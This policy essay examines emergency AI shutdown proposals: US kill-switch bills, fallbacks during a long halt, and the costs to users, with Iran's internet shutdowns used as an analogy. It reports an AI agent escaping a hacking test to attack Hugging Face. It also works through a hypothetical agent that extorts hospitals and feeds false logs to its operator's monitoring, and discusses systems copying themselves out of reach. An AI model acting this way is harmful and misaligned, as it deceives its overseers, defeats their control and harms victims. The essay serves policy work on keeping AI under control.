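Whatever the shutdowns cost, the figure can't serve as an estimate for an AI shutdown, because Iranians lost much more than AI. Besides most access to foreign AI services, they lost contact with relatives abroad, foreign news, online customers and many ways of paying or getting paid. Khademi, for example, could still have sold her jackets on Instagram if only AI services had been cut off.

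After the January shutdown, the authorities kept blocking most of the internet but put ChatGPT on a short list of approved foreign services, according to Aceto and colleagues. For about a month, Iranians with working connections could use ChatGPT but not most of the internet, which is nearly the opposite of what people would experience in an AI shutdown.

How the losses developed is more relevant than their size. A company that sells AI-based software could also run out of savings after a few weeks, lay off its staff and lose its customers for good. Its clients might manage with a backlog for a few days but have to hire people or drop services after a month. The Iranian shutdowns provide no figures for how quickly this would happen in an AI shutdown.

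Iran had one advantage over a country in a worldwide AI shutdown, because foreign companies and Iranians abroad still had the internet. But people in an AI shutdown could still phone each other, read the news and organize against the decision. The authority that ordered the shutdown would therefore find it much harder to hide the harm, or to continue it for seven weeks after the stated reason had weakened.

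## Proposals for emergency AI shutdown orders

The emergency powers over AI that US politicians proposed in 2026 would mostly stop one company's system while rival systems kept running. They are much narrower than the shutdown by Iran's government, which cut the whole country off from the global internet.

The proposals came after an AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in July. The agent was running on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, and had broken out of an internal test of the models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lawmakers took this as evidence that voluntary commitments by AI companies weren't enough, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

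### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, end all access to it, or suspend particular accounts. The government could order a company to use these means after certain incidents.

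| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| What triggers an order? | Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; interference with a shutdown; hiding from monitoring; or loss of control |
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Which systems? | Those that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology the year before |
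| How fast must the company act? | "As soon as practicable" |
| How long does the order last? | No limit |
| Who reviews it? | The Secretary, if the company asks, and a federal appeals court |
| What about users? | The company must notify them where practicable, but nobody has to provide a replacement |

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the bill's targets as systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but only the first trigger requires any harm. On a literal reading, an agent that hid a failed task from monitoring software might meet another trigger. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, so taking a whole model offline for this would be hard to defend, but suspending one account might not be.

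In another way the trigger is strict, because the Secretary has to determine that an incident has already occurred. The US order that took two Claude models offline in June probably wouldn't have met this test, because Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by testing the model, and the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

That exclusion also makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face hack. The agent started in a structured test but then attacked a real company. One of the models also hadn't been released, and the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to others. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would write the detailed rules, might settle this, since it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

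The revenue threshold leaves out a start-up in its first year of sales, however dangerous its model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described the threshold as very high and thought this should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI. They wouldn't have to build a kill switch, but they could still lose the service if the government ordered their supplier to use one.

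Congressman Ted Lieu said in an August article posted by his office that the bill as written doesn't cover models that people can download and run themselves. He called them a difficult problem because a company can't easily fix a model once people have their own copies.

A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. For a company that had just reached the revenue threshold, the maximum fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep about 85% of its revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which might be a stronger deterrent.

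A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request fails. The model can stay off throughout, so a mistaken order could last a week. The company can also petition the appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill gives no such right to a hospital or any other customer that has lost the service.

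The bill gives customers little else. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It doesn't have to require anything on either point. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the harm to people who rely on the model. California's utilities neglected the harm to their customers when they shut off power in 2019.

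The duty to maintain a working switch may be the most useful part of the bill, because it could lead companies to discover a missing switch before an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. However, the bill doesn't require companies to practise using the switch, whereas California's utilities have to rehearse a power shutoff every year.

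The government might also hear about an incident late, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. That is a long time if the system is still doing damage.

### Kennedy, Kean and Newsom

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed leaving shutdown decisions to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and make the developer responsible for activating it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He worried that a model able to improve itself might escape effective human control.

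A company usually knows its own system best and could switch it off without waiting for officials to consult each other. But it would lose money by doing so, and might disagree about the danger, as Anthropic did in June. Kennedy's approach works well if the company wants to stop the system and needs a reliable way to do it, but it doesn't help much if the company refuses.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

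Paul had a point about scope, since a broad definition could cover a lot of harmless software. The Lieu–Moran bill mostly avoids this problem by covering only large developers. But if one of those developers supplied the model behind the prescription software, shutting down the model could still stop the software.

Paul's objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary process. On 24 September Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name. According to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch.

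None of these bills had good prospects in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy's bill and two other Senate AI bills had no timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window for Congress to act on AI before the November elections was "essentially shut". Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, described the blocked request as the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation.

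California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". In November, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) listed the order with the congressional bills and still described all of these measures as proposals. A governor's executive order can direct state agencies, but it generally can't impose new duties on private companies unless an existing law allows it. It therefore seems safer to treat Newsom's order as a step towards a shutdown power than as the power itself.

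In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that it is dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would stop, and when stopping it would be justified. The two main bills differ on who decides, but the Lieu–Moran bill, taken by itself, is clear on that point. The objection applies better to that bill's broad triggers and to the choice it gives the Secretary between suspending one account and shutting down an entire system.

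### Narrow and broad shutdowns

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare AI kill switches to the emergency systems that halt a process in refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. But an AI system has many possible switches, at what they call different intervention levels. These switches can be in the software, the network connections, the chips that run the model, or the buildings that house them.

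Each level allows narrow or broad action. On the network, an operator could block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, staff could disconnect one chip or the whole building. The person able to carry out the shutdown may not work for the company that made the model, so an authority has to work out whom to contact.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader action may cause more disruption because it also stops things unrelated to the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model runs in one data centre and has 1,000 innocent customers, who each get 100 a day of value from it. They can do 80% of this work with another model. The same data centre also runs ordinary websites and databases for 1,000 other businesses. These are also worth 100 a day to each business, but the businesses can replace only 10% of them at short notice.

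| What the authority stops | Innocent customers affected | Their loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| One account, by mistake | 1 | 20 |
| The whole model | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| The whole data centre | 2,000 | 110,000 |

Shutting down the data centre costs five and a half times as much as shutting down the model, and most of the extra loss is unrelated to AI. It could also achieve less, because the dangerous user could still use the model if the provider also ran it in a second building.

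The right way to shut down an AI system depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or withdrawing access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may take several broader actions at once, and more people to coordinate them. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that the authority find the source of the problem, choose the least disruptive action that will stop it, and check that it worked. This is sensible but hard to do quickly, and an authority that can't locate the problem precisely will probably have to shut down more than it needs to.

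### Cutting the electricity

Turning off the power is the bluntest option and perhaps the one people think of first. In the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough to stop an escaped AI, according to Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They treat it as the last of six steps:

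| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the business running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
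| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and the data centre's landlord | They miss a connection, or the legal powers don't fit |
| Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses machines abroad |

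Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system could be running in a smaller, less noticeable building than the one where it was trained. Officials would then need a legal basis for the order. If the companies involved wouldn't cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. The paper found the other legal powers uncertain.

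Even a valid shutdown order might not work. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, and a data centre hosting a dangerous AI system could do the same. California's utilities don't face this problem when they cut power to prevent fires, because they only need to stop electricity flowing through their own lines, whether or not customers have generators.

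Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on moderately dangerous systems running on machines that officials can identify. If civilization were threatened, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Cutting the power probably wouldn't work if an agent could copy itself to new machines faster than officials could find it.

The main example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented data-centre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines running it.

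The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much here. The firm probably wouldn't earn $500 million a year from the model, so the Secretary couldn't give it an order under the bill. The developer would be large enough to receive an order, but its switch wouldn't shut down the firm's copy. CISA could lower the $500 million threshold, though this would bring more small companies under the rules.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This criticism mostly applies to the Lieu–Moran bill. The bill requires working shutdown switches and later inspections to check that a company has obeyed, but both work only if a large company still controls the system.

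The steps aren't independent, either. A capable system might defeat several at once by falsifying its records and persuading its operator that nothing was wrong. Officials could therefore place too much confidence in a list of six safeguards.

### The British refusal

The UK government rejected calls for a new "last-resort power" to stop an attack by a rogue AI. The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026).

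This is surely right about AI in general. A British order could close a data centre in Britain, but it couldn't directly stop a model running in another country. Britain could tell a foreign company to block British users, as Italy effectively did with ChatGPT in 2023, but people could try to get round the block with a VPN. A block also wouldn't stop an attacker using the model from abroad. The US government is in a stronger position because several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, are American.

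But the government's statement is a weaker argument against a power to stop particular systems. Officials who can't turn off all AI might still need to close one British data centre or disconnect one company's agent. A power limited to British territory would not cover many dangerous systems. Whether the systems it did cover would justify the risk of misuse or error depends on how much AI runs in Britain and whether existing laws already let officials stop it.

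### How an emergency order would feel to users

Most orders under the Lieu–Moran bill would probably be emergency shutdowns. The Secretary can act only after an incident, when there may be good reason to hurry, and the bill sets no minimum notice for users. The company has to tell users about the order, but the message could easily arrive after the service has stopped. For less urgent problems, the Secretary could order the company to withdraw the system more slowly, or only to reduce what it can do.

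For the first few hours, users would be in much the same position as in an accidental outage. An order would normally cover one company, so many users could switch to a rival, but the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the rivals about the extra traffic.

A shutdown would differ from an outage mainly in its later stages, because the company might fix the problem on the first day and still have to wait for permission to restart the model. The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so restarting could be quick once permitted. But the bill doesn't define when a model is safe enough to return, and the government could keep the company's technical evidence confidential, so users would have little idea when the model would be back.

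Congress could make shutdown orders expire after, say, two weeks unless the Secretary renewed them and gave reasons. This would give users a date to plan around and make it harder to leave a model off through inertia. But a dangerous model could come back online if officials missed the deadline, so the Secretary would need to start reviewing the evidence well before the order expired.

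## Proposals for a long halt, and the fallbacks it would need

An emergency order against one company wouldn't be enough if every system of a certain kind were dangerous. For example, if any sufficiently capable model could help an amateur design a biological weapon, stopping one company would leave its rivals' models just as dangerous, and its customers would switch to those models.

Some proposals would stop a whole class of AI systems at once, with no fixed end date. Most of them would stop companies from building stronger models but let people keep using the ones they have. A few could also halt models already in use, and people would then need fallbacks that last much longer than an afternoon.

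### Why every provider, and why no date

O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that less cautious rivals could overtake a company that withdrew a model for safety's sake. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements are easy to make while a general pause looks unlikely, but they suggest that companies would resist a general halt less than an order to stop alone.

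It's also hard to say when such a halt should end, because nobody has a fix for AI systems that might escape human control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever fully remove the causes of loss of control. Even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, they might still malfunction now and then. The paper recommends permanent precautions, including emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but not a permanent halt. If it's right, an authority that promised to keep AI off until it was perfectly safe would probably never turn it back on.

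An authority can still set a date for the halt to end. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and *A Narrow Path* proposes preventing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for two decades. These periods are guesses about how long the safety work will take, and the work may not be finished when they end. A licensing system would be more flexible, since regulators could let systems back one at a time as each passed its tests.

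### Halting development and ending use

Companies train an AI model on huge amounts of data, adjust it in post-training, and then run it to answer people's requests, which engineers call inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the power to restrict each of these stages as a separate capacity. The researchers mainly want to stop AI from becoming more capable anywhere in the world. But if dangerous systems already exist, restricting training comes too late, and authorities have to restrict inference.

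A halt on training takes nothing away from users on the first day. A hospital's model works as well as it did the day before. People lose later improvements, such as a better model that would have caught more cancers two years later. That loss could be very large, but it can't be measured from an outage, which only interrupts systems people already use. The CrowdStrike crash is therefore relevant only to a halt that also ends the use of existing models.

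The proposals differ on this:

| Proposal | Stronger models | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | No development until a new department has set rules | Stay on, but sellers later need a charter |
| Same bill: ban on warning traits | Illegal if they have even one trait | Illegal on the same terms |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | Allowed, but only in existing data centres | Stay on |
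| Global moratorium on making AI chips | Slowed by a shortage of chips | Stay on |
| "Last-minute Wake-up" plan | Strict worldwide limits on training | Restricted if they pose a risk |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people at most tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it would also pause work on any system that takes at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

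That condition depends on the government, not the technology. The pause could end with the danger unresolved, or last for years because Congress hadn't funded the department. An AI company couldn't shorten it by making a safer model. Sanders's earlier bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) received in March, sets a similar condition. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

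Casar said the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act wouldn't pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). However, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out. These characteristics include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

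The article is hostile to the bill, but this reading follows fairly directly from the wording. Casar may have meant that smaller systems would stay on. If so, the bill would end the use of the best models and leave weaker ones as a fallback, which would go much further than pausing development. The ban on possession could also make the shutdown hard to reverse. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights, whereas this ban would presumably force the company to delete the model or hand it over.

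Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Even this bill could affect ordinary users if Congress drafted it as a ban on models capable of AI research, because a model that can write code for AI research can also write code for a bank. A ban on using models for AI research would not affect the bank, but somebody would have to check what the models were doing.

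Checking is difficult because companies can use many of the same chips for training and for answering customers. The Last-minute Wake-up plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* begins after AI has caused serious harm. Authorities would respond to the emergency and then control AI chips worldwide, either shutting them off completely or allowing only work they could verify. According to the paper, inspectors could monitor whole data centres without new technology, but monitoring through software or special features built into the chips lacks even working prototypes. Chips that can run models but can't efficiently train them would need significant further work.

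If inspectors couldn't distinguish chips used to develop AI from chips used only to serve customers, they might have to switch off both. A halt meant for development would then also stop people from using existing systems. Governments that want to avoid this would need to build the monitoring tools before the halt begins.

A halt could also be too strict. If it forbade all further training, companies couldn't repair models still in use, which would become less safe as people found new ways round their safeguards. Anthropic made such a repair in July, when it brought Fable 5 back by training a new classifier to block a dangerous technique.

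Another gap in national laws is that other countries may not pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would tell the new department to pursue international agreements, but the American pause would begin without waiting for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to this. If American customers could still use foreign models, the halt would disrupt them less but would also be less effective.

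### Older models, ordinary software and people

If a halt did end the use of the most capable models everywhere, switching to a rival, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude, would no longer work, because the rivals' best models would be off too. That would leave three kinds of fallback.

An older or weaker model is the quickest fallback, since it accepts the same kind of request. It works only if it doesn't pose the danger that prompted the halt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions as well if it can't tell whether reverting to them would solve the problem. Finding enough chips for everyone who switches might be easier than in an accidental outage, because the chips that ran the banned models would be available and a smaller model usually needs fewer.

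Ordinary software, such as a fixed set of rules for spotting suspicious payments, is more predictable. But it can do only what somebody programmed it to do, and companies often stop maintaining it once AI takes over. A bank that deleted its old rules would have to write new ones while payments kept arriving.

People can handle the widest range of work but are the slowest to add. They need training, and they may depend on AI tools without realizing it. A chemical plant's emergency system can stop the plant safely by closing the valves within seconds, without any AI. Keeping the plant running by hand for three days would be much harder, particularly if the younger operators have never done it with the AI switched off.

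In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen if the AI failed. A use is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over in time, "degradable" if the firm could manage with something worse, such as manual work, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. Shelby wrote this for British financial firms, mainly with the loss of a single provider in mind. In a general halt, a firm would need to sort its uses again, because a use would become irreducible if its only fallback was another company's model, even if the firm had properly arranged that fallback.

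### Requiring a safe fallback

A regulator could require AI providers to have a safe fallback, meaning a tested way to take a dangerous model offline without stopping the work that depends on it. Suppose a company uses a model to watch its network for intruders, and the provider learns that copies of this model have been helping with attacks. The provider warns its customers and sends their requests to an older, trusted model, with the instructions rewritten to suit it. The company puts human security experts on call, because the older model will miss more intruders. Once the provider has found and fixed the problem, it turns the newer model back on. The provider and its customers would have planned and rehearsed all these steps in advance.

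Other industries have similar duties. Hospitals must have backup power, pilots must be able to fly when the autopilot disconnects, and stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading during a crash. Backup power is the closest comparison, but a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, whereas a weaker model gives different answers, and a hospital would have to find out which were good enough.

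The case for making fallbacks compulsory is that the provider pays for them while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fallback costs 2 a day to keep ready, or 730 a year, and would save 40 a day during a shutdown. An occasional one-day outage wouldn't justify the expense. But the fallback would save 14,600 in a year-long halt, so it would be worth having if the chance of such a halt in any year was above 5%.

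This leaves out a benefit to everyone else, which the provider has little reason to count. Officials can switch off a dangerous model sooner and with less fear of being wrong if they know that hospitals and banks can carry on without it.

The costs could be higher than in this example. A provider would have to keep an old model working, reserve chips for a sudden rush of users and test the switch whenever either model changed. Its customers would have to adapt their software too. Small companies might struggle to do all this, and an old model that nobody had updated might be easier to misuse. A regulator could limit the duty to uses where a sudden loss would be dangerous, such as managing patients' medication, and exempt uses where people can wait, such as tutoring students.

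To prepare for a halt on all models above a certain size, the regulator would also need to test the fallback with every such model switched off, since the halt might cover the older model too.

Shelby doubts that fallbacks that exist only on paper would help much, arguing that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control" (a safeguard). Firms often name human oversight as their answer to an AI failure, but this works only if they have enough staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls the fallback fictional if the firm has shut down the old manual process.

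A weaker model needs the same scrutiny. Shelby warns that an AI system can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, so a monitor that checks only whether it responds will miss the problem. A firm that switched to an older model could rely on such a monitor on the first day of a halt and wrongly believe its fallback was working. It would have to decide beforehand how many wrong answers it could accept, and check samples of the answers against that limit.

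### One company without its AI

One of Shelby's examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The AI is degradable because the firm still has a staffed contact centre, but managers will be tempted to cut the centre until it's too small to take over.

A furniture retailer receives 10,000 questions a day. It used to employ 400 people to answer them. Now AI answers 8,000, and the 100 people who are left answer the other 2,000, or 20 each. Under the company's emergency plan, the contact centre will take over if the AI fails. The plan was realistic when the company wrote it, but nobody has changed it since the other 300 left.

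Then a general halt takes every suitable model offline. On the first day, the staff skip their breaks, work late and answer 30 questions each. The company switches back on its old automated phone menu, which handles another 1,000 simple questions. The other 6,000 customers get no answer. If the AI came back the next morning, it could clear most of the backlog in a day, and few people would remember the disruption.

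The AI doesn't come back. After a month the staff can't keep working late, so they go back to answering 20 questions each. The company has borrowed 100 people from its shops and warehouse, who are new to the work and manage 10 each. The number of unanswered questions is still 6,000 a day, but now nobody is doing the borrowed workers' usual jobs, so deliveries are late and more customers call.

After a year the company has replaced the old arrangement it had been patching. It has hired 300 people, sent the borrowed workers back and improved the phone menu and online forms, which now handle 2,000 questions a day.

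| Time since the AI stopped | People answering | Questions they answer per day | Handled by ordinary software | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100, working late | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| One month | 100, plus 100 borrowed | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| One year | 400 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

If the first day's result had continued all year, 2.19 million questions would have gone unanswered. If the number instead stayed at 6,000 a day for 30 days and then fell steadily to zero over the next 180 days as the new staff arrived, the total would be 720,000, about a third as many. But at $150 a day each, the new staff would cost about $11 million in the first year and $45,000 a day after that. The company would save some of this by no longer paying for the AI.

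A one-day outage would have overstated the problem of unanswered questions and shown nothing of the wage bill. It would also have made overtime look like a solution, when overtime worked only because everyone expected it to end.

The company could have carried out its plan if it had kept the other 300 people, but they would have cost $45,000 a day to do very little, and saving that money was probably why it bought the AI. Shelby's standard runs into this problem if firms apply it to everything. Firms could prepare more cheaply by deciding which questions can't wait, such as reports of a collapsed bed, and keeping enough trained people to answer those. British financial regulators already require something similar. Firms must identify their important services, set the maximum disruption each could tolerate, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis.

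The result also depends a lot on which models the halt allows. If the retailer could use a weaker model that answered 5,000 questions a day, it would eventually need 150 people and have to hire only 50. This assumes that the model and the improved phone menu wouldn't just handle the same easy questions. A halt that allows such models could be several times cheaper for users than one that bans them all, so it matters a great deal whether the weaker models are safe.

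### What time makes easier and harder

The retailer recovered because it had time to hire. In a general halt, thousands of other companies would be trying to hire the same people. If hiring took the rest of the year instead of six months, about 1.2 million questions would go unanswered. But the retailer's customers would be less likely to leave, since its competitors would be struggling too.

Some work would take much longer to restore. A contact centre can train a new employee in weeks, but training a radiologist takes a hospital more than a year. The experienced people who have to do the teaching are also the ones already covering for the missing AI. If they have retired, the hospital has to rebuild the skill before it can expand.

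Manual skills fade mostly before a halt, while the AI is working well and nobody needs them. O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence on AI to grow as more people adopted it and used it for more sensitive work. The same halt would therefore be harder to bear in five years than now. Once it had begun, people would get better at working without AI through daily practice.

Regular drills can slow the loss of skill. A hospital or power company might switch its AI off for 72 hours each year and see whether staff could keep essential services within safe limits. The drill would cost money. It could also cause mistakes, so staff would need to be able to turn the AI back on. It would be a good test of the first few days of a halt, but a year's halt would need different preparations, such as keeping some experienced trainers and an up-to-date list of former staff willing to return.

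The temptation to break a halt would probably grow. If the retailer secretly resumed using a banned model, it could save most of that $45,000 a day, and its honest competitors would notice its lower prices. Countries would face the same temptation on a larger scale. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act threatens violators with up to 20 years in prison in some cases, but American courts would have little power over a laboratory abroad.

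Cheating could also get easier, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If this continued, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would allow stronger models every year. Users would get better fallbacks, but these would eventually be as dangerous as the models the halt had removed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* therefore includes banning some research and possibly tracking the most important researchers. These measures are intrusive, and a government might find them harder to defend as the memory of the original danger faded.

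There would also be some pressure to keep the halt in place. The retailer's 300 new employees would lose their jobs if the AI came back, and companies that had paid to rebuild their operations might not want to do so again. When an authority allowed the AI to return, a cautious company could have it suggest answers for a few weeks while staff still made the decisions, and could keep enough of those staff to manage another halt.
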